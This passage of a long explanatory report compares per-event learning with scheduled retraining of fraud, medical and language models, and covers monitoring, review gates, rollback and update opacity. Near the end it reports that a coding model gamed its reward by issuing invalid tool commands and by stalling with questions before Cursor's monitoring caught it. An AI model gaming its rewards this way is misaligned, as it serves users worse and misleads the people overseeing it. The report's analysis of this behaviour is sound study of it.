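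| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

XGBoost retrained on three months of data beat the Adaptive Random Forest, the best per-event learner, in all eight months, and so did an XGBoost model that was never updated. In August, when the newest data that model had been trained on were nine months old, it scored 22.6 and the forest scored 19.9.

Keeping old frauds in the training data by retraining on three months instead of one raised the average score by 22%. A month of data held about 540,000 accounts and at most about 540 frauds. Trained on only the latest month, XGBoost did slightly worse than the frozen model on average and worse than the Adaptive Random Forest in August. Amekoe and colleagues suspect that some fraud schemes return, which would explain why the frozen model did best in March.

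The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree scored far below the plain Hoeffding tree, despite its change detectors. Amekoe and colleagues attribute this to the detectors tracking overall errors, which genuine cases dominate, so the tree may discard the branches that recognise rare schemes.

The study covers one bank and tested only 15 configurations for each per-event learner and ten for each scheduled model. It also limited the per-event trees to a depth of six. A deeper forest might have narrowed the gap, but the forest would need to improve by about 65% to catch up, and its extra tuning attempts did not achieve that.

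### How label delay removes the head start

A simple calculation shows why per-event updating can matter much more in some settings than in others. Let L be the label delay and T the time between retrains. The newest events a per-event learner has learned from are L old. For a retrained model, they are L old just after a retrain and L + T old just before the next, so their average age is L + T/2 if fitting takes no time.

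| Label delay | Newest events in a per-event learner | Newest events in a model retrained nightly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours old | 12 hours old |
| 1 day | 24 hours old | 36 hours old |
| 30 days | 30 days old | 30.5 days old |

With immediate labels, the per-event learner can respond to a change half a day earlier on average than the scheduled model. With a 30-day label delay, it is still half a day ahead, but both models are learning from events at least 30 days old.

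Fraud labels are a special case because many of them arrive early. Amekoe and colleagues found that learning from these frauds within days did not beat waiting for a full month of labels. Part of the reason may be that the learner has no equally recent genuine payments to compare them with. In December, it receives frauds from December and genuine payments from November. If customers spend more before Christmas, the comparison with November will make large amounts look more suspicious than they are. A monthly retrain that waits for all labels compares frauds and genuine payments from the same period.

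Amekoe and colleagues also varied the delay on synthetic streams, up to an average of 70,000 events. Longer delays slowed recovery for both per-event and retrained models, but mattered little when the changes were mild. The best retrained model usually matched or beat the best per-event learner, however long the delay.

### Benchmarks in which neighbouring events resemble each other

Many public streams give a per-event learner an advantage that has little to do with learning. If the labels come in runs of 100, a rule that repeats the previous label is right 99% of the time. If the rule can look up the latest label only once every 50 events, its average accuracy falls to about 75%, solely because it gets the labels later.

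Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, measured this effect on real learners. They took three well-known streams on which per-event trees had done well: electricity prices, forest types and photographs of outdoor objects. A Hoeffding tree with a DDM detector first updated after every event and then only every 50 events. The scores are Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

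| Stream | Repeating the previous label | Tree updated after every event | Tree updated every 50 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Forest types | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Outdoor objects | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The tree's scores do not include a correction for a fault in the scoring software. With the correction, the per-event tree scores 0.57 on forest types, still far below the rule that repeats the previous label. Neighbouring labels match unusually often in these three streams, so the falls may be less sharp in other streams.

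The bank processes fifty payments in about four seconds. A learner whose skill depends on labels this recent loses that skill at a bank whose labels arrive days or weeks later, even if frauds come in clusters.

The main experiment compared 17 methods on 24 streams, including batch trees refitted from scratch every 50 events and trees that updated after every event. An ordinary tree fitted to the latest 500 events had an average rank of 5.2, where lower is better. The best per-event tree, which used a detector to decide when to start again, had an average rank of 7.9, and the plain Hoeffding tree had 11.6.

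The new method, the time-neutralising tree, did best at 4.8 when it also used only the latest 500 events. It treats an event's arrival time as one more feature while it is being fitted:

1. At each node, it finds the best split on an ordinary feature and the best split on time.
2. If time separates the classes better by a set margin, old and recent events probably conflict in that part of the data.
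3. It divides those events into periods and compares the mix of labels in each with the most recent one.
4. It drops the periods whose mix differs and goes on with the rest.

Because the old events stay in storage, the next tree can use them again if the old conditions return. The filter could keep misleading old events if fraud in some group moved from night payments to daytime payments while its overall share stayed the same, a weakness that Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge.

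Storing data is not enough when the correct rule keeps changing. On a synthetic stream of that kind, a random forest scored 0.39 when retrained without the time filter and 0.76 when retrained with it, compared with 0.72 for an Adaptive Random Forest.

Gower-Winter and colleagues found a closer result when they compared forests. On six of 11 streams, the Adaptive Random Forest was more accurate than a random forest refitted to all past data. When both could update only at the same intervals, every 50 to 5,000 events, it was more accurate on three. It was still the most consistent of all the methods when it could learn after every event, so immediate updating has a real advantage where labels are available immediately.

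### Model class and tuning

*Batch-incremental versus instance-incremental learning in dynamic and evolving data* (Read, Bifet and colleagues, 2012) was the first in-depth comparison of the two approaches. According to Amekoe and colleagues' summary, an ensemble of Hoeffding trees was slower but more accurate than a batch ensemble of at most ten models, each fitted to 500 events. The batch ensemble was a weak baseline, since at the bank's fraud rate 500 payments would contain 0.5 frauds on average.

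A later comparison doubled the batch size to 1,000 events and gave the same result when every model used fixed settings. Tuning then raised the average accuracy of one batch ensemble by 14%. Amekoe and colleagues tuned both batch and per-event models on the first tenth of each synthetic stream, and the best batch models usually matched or beat the per-event models, even when labels arrived immediately. They also found that per-event trees were sensitive to this tuning. The trees did well under the conditions they were tuned for, struggled after a change, and recovered when the old conditions returned.

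The form of the model can matter more than how often it updates. On a stream where the classes were separated by a straight boundary that moved, per-event logistic regression had the best AUC, 94.9% against 92.9% for retrained XGBoost. On a stream generated by if-then rules, logistic regression scored 58% and XGBoost 97%.

Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in operations data:

| Data | Logistic regression, retrained | Random forest, retrained | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive Random Forest |
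|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google jobs | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Backblaze disks | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Alibaba jobs | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Retrained logistic regression scored almost the same as a Hoeffding tree on the Google data and worse on the Alibaba data. The large advantage of scheduled retraining came from the stronger model. On the disk data, the per-event learners were among the best methods. Lyu and colleagues speculate that this was because the disks' failure rate changed gradually, while the failure rates of computing jobs jumped between periods.

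Scheduled retraining sometimes took less computing time than per-event updating. In Amekoe and colleagues' synthetic tests, the Adaptive Random Forest took an average of 3,702 seconds per run, compared with 1,689 for retrained XGBoost and 60 for a single Hoeffding tree. In Lyu and colleagues' disk data, the Adaptive Random Forest took 29 hours to make its predictions and the retrained random forest took four minutes, though differences in software probably explain some of that gap.

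### Correct answers that an update breaks

Two models with the same accuracy can be right about different cases. Suppose a bank's old model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds, and the new one catches 820 but misses 100 that the old one caught. The score has improved, but a gang whose method the bank used to stop can now get through.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measure this with a score they call backward trust compatibility:

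compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

For the bank's frauds it would be 700/800, or 87.5%. One example of the danger is a company that scans receipts and checks the names on them against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." written with zeros. If an update makes the scanner read zeros as letters, its overall accuracy can rise while the fakes pass the check.

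Retraining makes some correct predictions wrong even when the data has not changed. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models on the same credit data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The models were 70.5% accurate on average, and the second kept only 94.5% of the first one's correct answers. About 4% of all cases therefore went from right to wrong, and a similar number must have gone from wrong to right. They also report that the first model had made 78.3% of the second model's errors too, but the other two figures imply about 87%.

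Logistic regression has a single best solution, so two fully trained copies should agree almost completely. The difference between copies probably comes from stopping training early, and a bank could reduce it by starting each nightly fit from the previous night's weights. With larger, noisier training sets, compatibility often fell significantly even as accuracy rose.

Changes in a per-event learner and a retrained model have to be compared over the same length of time. Comparing them version by version may make the per-event learner look more stable, because each update changes little. If each update broke one in a million of the original correct answers that remained, and no broken answers were repaired, about 37% of the original correct answers would be left after a day's million updates.

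Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared several aspects of behaviour across updates. Their logistic regression predicted which weeks would bring repeated episodes of severely high blood sugar, using glucose records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four strategies. Arbitrariness in the table reflects how often models fitted to resampled versions of the same data disagree about a patient:

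| Training data at each update | AUC | Gap between the sexes in share of true cases caught | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only, never updated | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Newest batch only | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data, same size as a batch | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| All past data | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Using all past data gave the least arbitrary predictions. Training on the random sample also gave a higher AUC than training on the newest batch, which had about the same number of examples, so covering more periods seems to help, as does having more data. A partial-fit model with a constant learning rate is closest to the newest-batch strategy, which has the shortest memory.

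In Bilionis and colleagues' table, training on the newest batch produced wider gaps by age and by parents' education than training on all past data, but it produced the smallest gap between the sexes. The table therefore only partly supports their conclusion that this strategy consistently widened gaps between groups.

Between 0% and 7% of predictions changed from one retrain to the next. More than a fifth of predictions flipped between successive versions for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The study was small, so these percentages represent only a few children. But overall AUC would not reveal such a difference even in a large study. A family that gets a warning one week and none the next also has reason to stop trusting the model.

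### Missing comparisons for per-event learners

Bilionis et al. and Srivastava et al. tested only models retrained in batches. None of the head-to-head studies above compared the number of correct answers a Hoeffding tree or partial-fit model loses in a day with the number lost in a nightly retrain. A fair test would score both on the same cases at the same times, and count rare frauds separately so that results on the many ordinary payments don't hide losses on the frauds.

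Dasari names label delay as a priority for further work. The experiment is worth repeating with labels that arrive weeks late, rare frauds and a stronger retrained model, because each could reverse the result. In the bank-transfer study, XGBoost gained 22% from old frauds, but the per-event learners had no store of old frauds to replay. Nobody knows how much of their deficit came from updating one event at a time and how much from forgetting.

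Combining the two methods is also worth testing, with a strong model retrained each night and a small per-event learner correcting it during the day. Dasari combined them only within one linear model, where retraining added nothing.

Monthly averages, such as those in the transfer study, can hide an hour in which a learner fails badly, and that hour may cost a bank more than any other that month. All of these experiments also replayed recorded data, so a model's decisions could not influence the labels it later received. A per-event learner that did well in them could still be the first to fail in a live feedback loop.

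## How a model that changes after every event can be reviewed

An hour of bad decisions is hard to catch even when staff are looking for it. To confirm that a model has become worse, they must collect labelled mistakes, and a per-event learner keeps changing while they do.

### How many events it takes to notice harm

Suppose a model normally gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the rate rises to 7%. By Hoeffding's inequality, an unchanged model has a chance of at most δ of showing an error rate g too high over n events, where

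n = ln(1/δ) / (2g²)

For a gap of two percentage points and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), n is about 5,800. The count depends only on the gap, so a small group of customers needs as many labelled events as the whole customer base, and they take longer to arrive. At the bank's million payments a day, with labels that arrive immediately:

| What gets worse | Relevant events needed | Payments in total | Time |
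|---|---|---|---|
| Error on all payments, 5% to 7% | 5,800 | 5,800 | 8 minutes |
| Error in a group that makes 1% of payments, 5% to 7% | 5,800 | 576,000 | 14 hours |
| Share of frauds missed, 20% to 22% | 5,800 | 5.8 million | 6 days |

Even these counts give only about a 50% chance of catching the rise, because a model with a true error rate of 7% will have an observed rate below 7% about half the time. A 99% chance takes about 23,000 events. The numbers are this large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcomes possible, and mistakes at a rate of 5% vary much less. A test designed for such rates needs about 640 events for a 50% chance and 3,000 for a 99% chance.

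Small deteriorations cause more extra mistakes before anyone confirms them than large ones do. By Hoeffding's bound, a 20-point rise in the error rate takes 58 events to confirm, during which the model makes about 12 extra mistakes. For a two-point rise the number of extra mistakes is about 115, and for a one-point rise it is about 230.

All of this assumes that one model gave all the answers. In the 14-hour case, 576,000 versions did, and the alarm is based on an average over versions that no longer exist. If the learner went wrong for an hour and then recovered, the small group would have made about 420 payments in that hour, too few for any of these tests to confirm a two-point rise.

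### Snapshots and replayable logs

Every other control depends on being able to recover an earlier version of the model. That takes a snapshot and a record of what the model has learned since.

1. Every hour, the system saves the weights or leaf statistics, together with the scaler, the event counter, the change detectors and the state of any random number generator.
2. Between snapshots, it logs each labelled event in the order in which the model learned from it.
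3. To recover the version that declined a particular payment, staff load the last snapshot before that payment and replay the log up to it.

Replaying an hour's 42,000 or so events takes about three seconds at the Hoeffding tree's 0.074 milliseconds per update in the test described earlier. If the model's answer to some case flipped once during the day, staff can find the version where it flipped by testing the middle version, then the middle version of the half that contains the flip, and so on. For a million versions, this takes twenty tests.

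With a log, the bank can also undo poisoning by replaying the day without the gang's reports. The replay is only approximate if the poisoned model's decisions influenced later events, because the log has no labels for payments that the model blocked but an unpoisoned model would have approved. Snapshots and logs do not detect problems by themselves, and storing a log reduces customers' privacy.

### A fixed set of critical cases

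The bank can keep a file of cases that the model must never get wrong, such as each known type of expensive fraud and typical genuine payments from each region. It can run the current model on these cases every N events, which is every 14 minutes at N = 10,000.

This control avoids most of the detection arithmetic. Staff already know the correct labels, so label delay doesn't matter, and the file can hold 5,800 payments from the small group, which would take 14 hours to arrive live. Because the cases stay the same, staff can see without a statistical test that the model now misses a fraud it caught an hour ago.

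The test file cannot contain a kind of fraud that nobody has seen yet, and old cases can become wrong as customers' habits change. The test also misses any failure that begins and ends between two runs. The test cases must stay out of training. If the bank replays old frauds to keep the model from forgetting them, it needs different ones for the test, or the score will mostly measure memory.

### A frozen reference model beside the live one

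A frozen copy of an approved version can score every payment alongside the live model without acting on any of them. Measuring how often the two models disagree requires no labels, so a sudden jump is visible within minutes. The disagreement rate doesn't show which model is right, though, and it should rise under real concept drift.

When labels do arrive, the pair becomes much more informative, because both models answered the same payments. This is the extra information the bank lacked when it had only the error rate and could not tell a changing world from a model that was damaging itself:

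| | Live model's errors steady | Live model's errors rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference's errors steady** | Nothing is wrong | The updates are probably doing harm |
| **Reference's errors rising** | The world changed, and the updates are helping | The world changed too fast, or the data feed is faulty |

The comparison is weakest for payments the live model declines, because they may never get a label. Reviewers also have to count fraud cases separately, because frauds are too rare to noticeably affect the overall disagreement.

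### Shadow learning and the review gate

The controls described so far detect harm after it has reached customers. A review gate tests a changed model before it affects customers. For a model that updates after every event, this means separating the version that learns from the version that acts.

1. A frozen version of the model answers customers.
2. A shadow copy learns from every event but affects no decision.
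3. At intervals, the system freezes the shadow copy as a candidate.
4. The candidate runs on the critical cases and on recent labelled payments, and the system compares its answers with those of the version in use.
5. If it passes, it replaces the version in use, perhaps on a small share of payments at first. If it fails, the bank keeps the current version and staff find out why.

The shadow test for a single split of a Hoeffding tree follows the same plan on a much smaller scale.

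With a gate, learning still happens after every event, but customers meet a series of frequent small releases, each of them fixed and tested. The cost is that the version in use is always somewhat out of date. If testing takes R and the interval between releases is T, its knowledge is on average R + T/2 older than the shadow copy's. With ten minutes of testing:

| Interval between releases | Releases a day | Average added age | Payments between releases |
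|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | 18 minutes | 10,400 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 40 minutes | 41,700 |
| 6 hours | 4 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 250,000 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 12 hours 10 minutes | 1,000,000 |

For card fraud, where labels take days or weeks, the delay from an hourly gate hardly matters. If a model's newest labels were 24 hours old, the gate would make them 24 hours and 40 minutes old. The delay does matter where labels arrive at once and conditions change within the hour, as they may in online advertising or the control of a machine.

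A short interval also leaves less evidence for each decision. An hour's payments are enough to measure the overall error rate but far too few to measure it for the 1% group, so an hourly gate has to rely on the critical cases for that group. A person also cannot seriously examine 24 candidates a day, so in practice an hourly gate has to be automatic, with people deciding only when a candidate fails or changes an unusual number of answers.

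### Daily caps and automatic rollback

A cap limits how much the model may change in a day, whatever its scores. The bank could require the current version to give the same answer as the morning's snapshot on at least 99.5% of a fixed file of payments. When the model reaches the limit, it stops learning until someone has looked at it. A cap protects well against sudden failures, such as an unscaled input, wind-up or a burst of false fraud reports.

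A daily cap on how many of a model's answers can change is a poor defence against slow changes. With a cap of 0.5%, a model that used its full allowance every day could change up to half its answers in a hundred days. Frauds also need their own cap, because they make up well under 0.5% of transactions and the model could change its answers on all of them without exceeding the general cap. When a new kind of fraud appears, the cap also limits the adaptation that the bank wants.

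Automatic rollback restores an earlier snapshot when a monitor raises an alarm. Three details decide whether it works:

- **Which snapshot.** If labels take three weeks, yesterday's copy may already contain the fault. The bank has to go back to the last version whose answers it has fully checked.
- **Whether learning continues.** If the processor is still sending amounts in the wrong currency, the restored model will learn the same error again, so learning has to stop until someone has repaired the feed.
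- **What changed.** If the world changed, the older model may be worse than the one it replaces. The frozen reference helps here, because its errors rise too.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't reverse the payments that the faulty version declined or correct the false labels it created. An attacker who can trigger alarms could also use rollback to erase what the model had learned about a new type of fraud.

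### Bio-creep

A model can still decline a long way when a gate approves each candidate for being "not noticeably worse" than the last. With an hour's 41,700 labelled payments and 99% confidence, the Hoeffding calculation can confirm a deterioration only if it exceeds about 0.7 percentage points. In the worst case, 24 hourly releases could each lose slightly less than that and pass, leaving the model almost 18 points worse after a day. Comparing both models on the same payments lets the test detect considerably smaller losses, but some will always be too small to detect.

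Drug researchers call this pattern bio-creep. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the previous one, a chain of approvals can end with a drug that hardly works. Jean Feng and colleagues applied the idea to policies for approving updates to medical software.

Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor, on the same recent events, limits the total loss across releases, not just the loss at each one. The reference becomes outdated, however. Once conditions have changed so much that the original model gets a fifth of its answers wrong, requiring candidates to be no worse than the original gives little protection. Someone then has to choose a new reference, and that choice deserves careful human review because every later release depends on it.

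### Hospital models that updated themselves

Medical researchers worked out much of this earlier, for models that updated more slowly and from far fewer events. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients from 12 Northwell Health hospitals in New York. Their model predicted whether a newly admitted patient would be alive after 28 days.

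Survival rose from 77.0% among the early patients to 89.1% among the later ones, so a model fitted to the first weeks of the pandemic underestimated later patients' chances of survival. It still ranked patients almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.758 compared with 0.772. But its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and what happened, rose from 0.047 to 0.119. Tracking only AUC would have missed most of the problem.

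Their update procedure was simple:

1. After every 500 new patients, measure the calibration error on the latest 2,000 whose outcomes are known.
2. If it exceeds 0.03, recalibrate. This multiplies the model's log-odds by one number and adds another, and leaves the rest of the model alone.
3. Otherwise, change nothing.

Calibration error over the later patients fell to 0.016. Adjusting only the added constant brought it to 0.021, and refitting the model with the same predictors brought it to 0.014. The static model would have led to worse decisions than the best simple policy over a wide range of preferences, while the updated versions were mostly useful.

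That amounts to fewer than 50 checks in two years, which a committee could review one by one. Levy and colleagues recommend that a clinician, a developer or both review the updates periodically rather than before each one. One weakness of the result is that triage and palliative-care teams used this score extensively, so some of the outcomes that drove the recalibration may have resulted from its use, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

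Recalibration is safer than refitting when data are scarce. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, replayed six years of lung transplants in the United States, about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter, and allowed an update every quarter. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

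| Policy | Updates | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Update only if statistical tests favour it | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 |
| Recalibrate by adding one number | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Recalibrate with both numbers | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Refit all 15 parameters | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Refitting on one quarter's patients was no better than doing nothing. Refitting on eight quarters of data did nearly as well as recalibration. The policy with statistical tests, a kind of review gate, halved the number of updates but did worse than recalibrating every time. Levy and colleagues object that the study is too optimistic, because each update used one-year outcomes that nobody would have known yet.

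Recalibration also suits per-event learning. The two numbers form a small partial-fit model on top of a frozen one, and Zinkevich's regret guarantee applies to it. Multiplying by one and adding zero leaves the frozen model's output unchanged, so the guarantee limits how much worse the updated model can do, on average, than the frozen one. Constant updating is not obviously better than updating on demand, though. In the COVID-19 study, a logistic regression updated by a Bayesian method at every check had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.015 for the same kind of model recalibrated only above the threshold.

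Recalibration moves all the scores together and keeps their order, so the model learns nothing new. A bank could use recalibration to correct the number of alarms but not to recognise a new kind of fraud.

### Monitors that stay valid under constant checking

Repeatedly checking against a fixed threshold such as 0.03 makes false alarms more likely, just as repeated checks make false splits more likely in a Hoeffding tree. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that avoids this problem. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that keep changing, and the explanation here follows that paper.

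1. Before release, staff measure the model's error on labelled data and compute an upper limit U that the true error probably does not exceed.
2. They choose a tolerance, the increase in error that they are willing to accept.
3. During use, the monitor computes a lower limit L on the average error since release. L comes from a confidence sequence, so it holds at every moment at once.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

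A monitoring method can check the model's error after every event and raise an alarm when the error rises beyond a tolerance. If the error never does, the probability of a false alarm over the model's whole life stays below a chosen level. The method makes no assumption about how the world changes, but it needs losses with a fixed minimum and maximum, and it needs independent events. Card payments are not independent.

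To cover a model that keeps learning, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the fixed model's losses with the loss of whichever version handled each event. The guarantee still holds, but it now applies to the average over all versions, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If U is 5.5%, the tolerance is one point, and the error jumps from 5% to 10% after ten million payments, the average passes 6.5% only after another 4.3 million payments, more than four days later. A bank could start a new monitor at each release, but it would then have to divide its allowance for false alarms among the monitors.

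The biggest limitation is still the need for labels. Schirmer and colleagues' main contribution is a version that works without labels, using the model's uncertainty instead, defined as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer.

1. On 1,000 labelled examples from before release, the monitor finds the uncertainty level that best separates wrong answers from right ones.
2. After each update, it runs the new version on the same examples and sets the level again, because updating can change how confident a model is in everything.
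3. On live data, it counts the share of answers above the level, which it flags as suspicious.
4. It subtracts the share of answers that were flagged but correct before release.

For plain errors, in simplified form:

error rate ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but correct before release

If the monitor flags 30% of live answers, and 4% of answers before release were flagged but correct, the live error rate is at least 26%, apart from a margin for chance. This bound holds only if the share of answers that are flagged but correct has risen since release by no more than the share of live answers that are wrong but not flagged. A model that became less confident but stayed correct would break this condition and could cause a false alarm.

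They tested this on image classifiers that adapted without labels. On heavily corrupted pictures, the alarm went off in under 25 steps for every adaptation method they tried. It stayed silent on ordinary pictures, and on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. When they set the learning rate far too high, so that a model collapsed and gave every picture the same label, the monitor flagged it soon after. A naive version that treated uncertainty as the error rate missed nearly every real violation.

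The settings were permissive, with a tolerance of five percentage points and an allowed false-alarm probability of 20%. The monitor also became too loose to raise an alarm for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different signal. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the condition without labels.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, which are the larger worry for a fraud model. A model that has forgotten a kind of theft will probably classify it as "genuine" with high confidence, so the monitor will not flag it. The lower limit will stay low and remain valid, but it will not help the bank.

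### Update opacity

Even a well-tested update can cause harm if the people who use the model do not understand what changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity, which occurs when experts cannot tell by inspecting the system why the current version answers an input differently from an earlier version.

For example, a doctor might enter a patient's details into a system and receive a diagnosis, then get a different diagnosis after an update for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. The doctor could face the same problem after moving to another hospital, where the copy of the system has learned from different patients.

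Hatherley's argument rests on the way people learn from experience when to trust a system and when to overrule it. Bansal and colleagues, whom Hatherley cites, found that updates disrupt this knowledge, and that person and machine perform worse together until the person has adjusted. Adjusting takes longer if nobody can explain the change. Explanations of the current version do not help, because they describe how the model works now, not what changed.

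One objection is that this is a double standard, since doctors change their minds and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley answers that unexplained changes do harm there too, as when guidance on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic and left staff confused and distrustful. Human experts can also answer questions about why their advice changed, small changes in what they know rarely overturn their judgement, and each expert affects far fewer decisions. The point about scale seems much stronger than the one about answering questions, because people can rationalise a change of mind after the fact, which is the fault Hatherley finds in software that generates explanations.

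Another objection is that users need no explanation if tests show that the updated system is reliable. Hatherley replies that what matters is how well the person and the system perform together, which a test of the system alone doesn't measure.

Hatherley considers several remedies and finds each one incomplete:

- **Explanations of the difference.** Software could explain why two versions disagree, but it would probably only approximate the real reasons.
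- **Update cards.** Developers could describe each change in a short document. Hatherley doubts that this is feasible for a system that changes every other day.
- **Compatibility.** Developers could favour updates that keep the old version's correct answers, at some cost in improvement.
- **Interpretable models.** A simple enough model lets users see what changed, and Hatherley thinks this may often be the best choice for now.

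Changes in a partial-fit model's scores are easier to explain than changes in a neural network's. In a logistic regression, the change in a payment's log-odds is exactly the sum of the changes in its weights, each multiplied by its feature. If the score of a foreign purchase rises from 5% to 18% and only the weight on "bought abroad?" has changed, from 1.0 to 2.5, that change fully explains the rise. Reviewers need the event log to find out why the weight rose. They can similarly compare two paths in a single shallow Hoeffding tree, but not in a forest of 100 trees.

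Update cards are unworkable at twelve versions a second. A review gate makes them possible because each release has a definite predecessor to compare it with, and the system could list the critical cases and customer groups whose answers changed. Daily releases would suit human readers better than hourly ones. No study here measured whether people cope better with many tiny changes than with an occasional large one. Tiny changes may be less disruptive, but they give users no particular moment to check their assumptions.

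### Language models that learn from use

Most chatbots avoid the problem because the large language models behind them don't learn after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name has stored it in a separate database and looks it up. If the weights changed with every piece of feedback, hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget parts of its training.

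A few companies update model weights from live use. The best documented is Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method works properly only on data from the current version, so Cursor has to release often. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

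By March 2026 the company was doing the same with Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, one cycle takes about five hours:

1. The current version serves users, and the system turns billions of tokens of their interactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
3. The new version runs on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
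4. If the results are good, it goes live.

This is a review gate with four or five releases a day. In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of the model's edits survived in the code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided any penalty. Declined payments leave the same kind of gap in the bank's data. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code if Cursor hadn't noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

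Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users complain when a model cheats. That holds only to the extent that the reward captures what users want, which it didn't in either case. They credit monitoring, rather than the tests before release, with catching the second trick, which suggests that a gate needs to track a model's behavior as well as its scores.

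The startup Trajectory sells continual learning to companies that have no training team. It retrains freely available models on feedback from a client's users. Its clients include the legal AI company Harvey and the financial AI company Rogo, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Updates have to pass the client's own test suites and approval process before they go live, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*. The quality of the review therefore depends on the client. Baseten, a hosting company that works with Trajectory, reports on its blog that under continual learning a new version fails Baseten's technical checks about once an hour, while a conventional team might see such a failure once a quarter. Those checks test whether a version runs correctly on Baseten's servers, so they would not catch one that runs correctly but gives bad legal advice.

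All of these systems collect large batches and release fixed versions instead of learning after every event. They do this for practical reasons as well as for safety. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from users so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress.

Researchers are moving closer to models that learn while in use. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen but lets a small memory module change its own weights when something surprising happens. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a later Google method, which the company presented on 27 October 2026. The model alternates between waking and sleep phases. While awake, it holds new information in short-term components. While asleep, it takes no input, moves that information into fresh long-term weights and practises on examples it generates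 itself. When it learned several unfamiliar languages in turn, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. The sleep phase would be a natural place for a review gate because the model is already offline.

In November 2026, a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights without ordinary training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model could test itself up to 20 times per session and then submit or withdraw its edit. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so neither gains nor damage could accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers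 ask that a person approve every model produced in this way.

According to a 2026 column in Mint, a safety test before release covers only what the model could do on the day of the test, and the more the model's weights change afterwards, the more likely it is to forget its safety training. Dangerous requests that a language model should refuse would then be its equivalent of the rare frauds, and would have to be among its critical cases at every release.

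## What regulators require of systems that keep learning

Regulators normally test one version of a product and approve that version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A model that updates after every event soon differs from the version that was tested. During a three-month review, the bank's fraud model would go through another 90 million versions.

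A regulator can require the model to stop learning before approval, or it can approve a range of future changes together with the model. The fraud model and a bedside risk score are both test cases for these rules. The risk score estimates whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within a day, and it learns from each outcome. With 40 outcomes a day, it updates about every 36 minutes.

### Feedback loops and poisoning in the EU's AI Act

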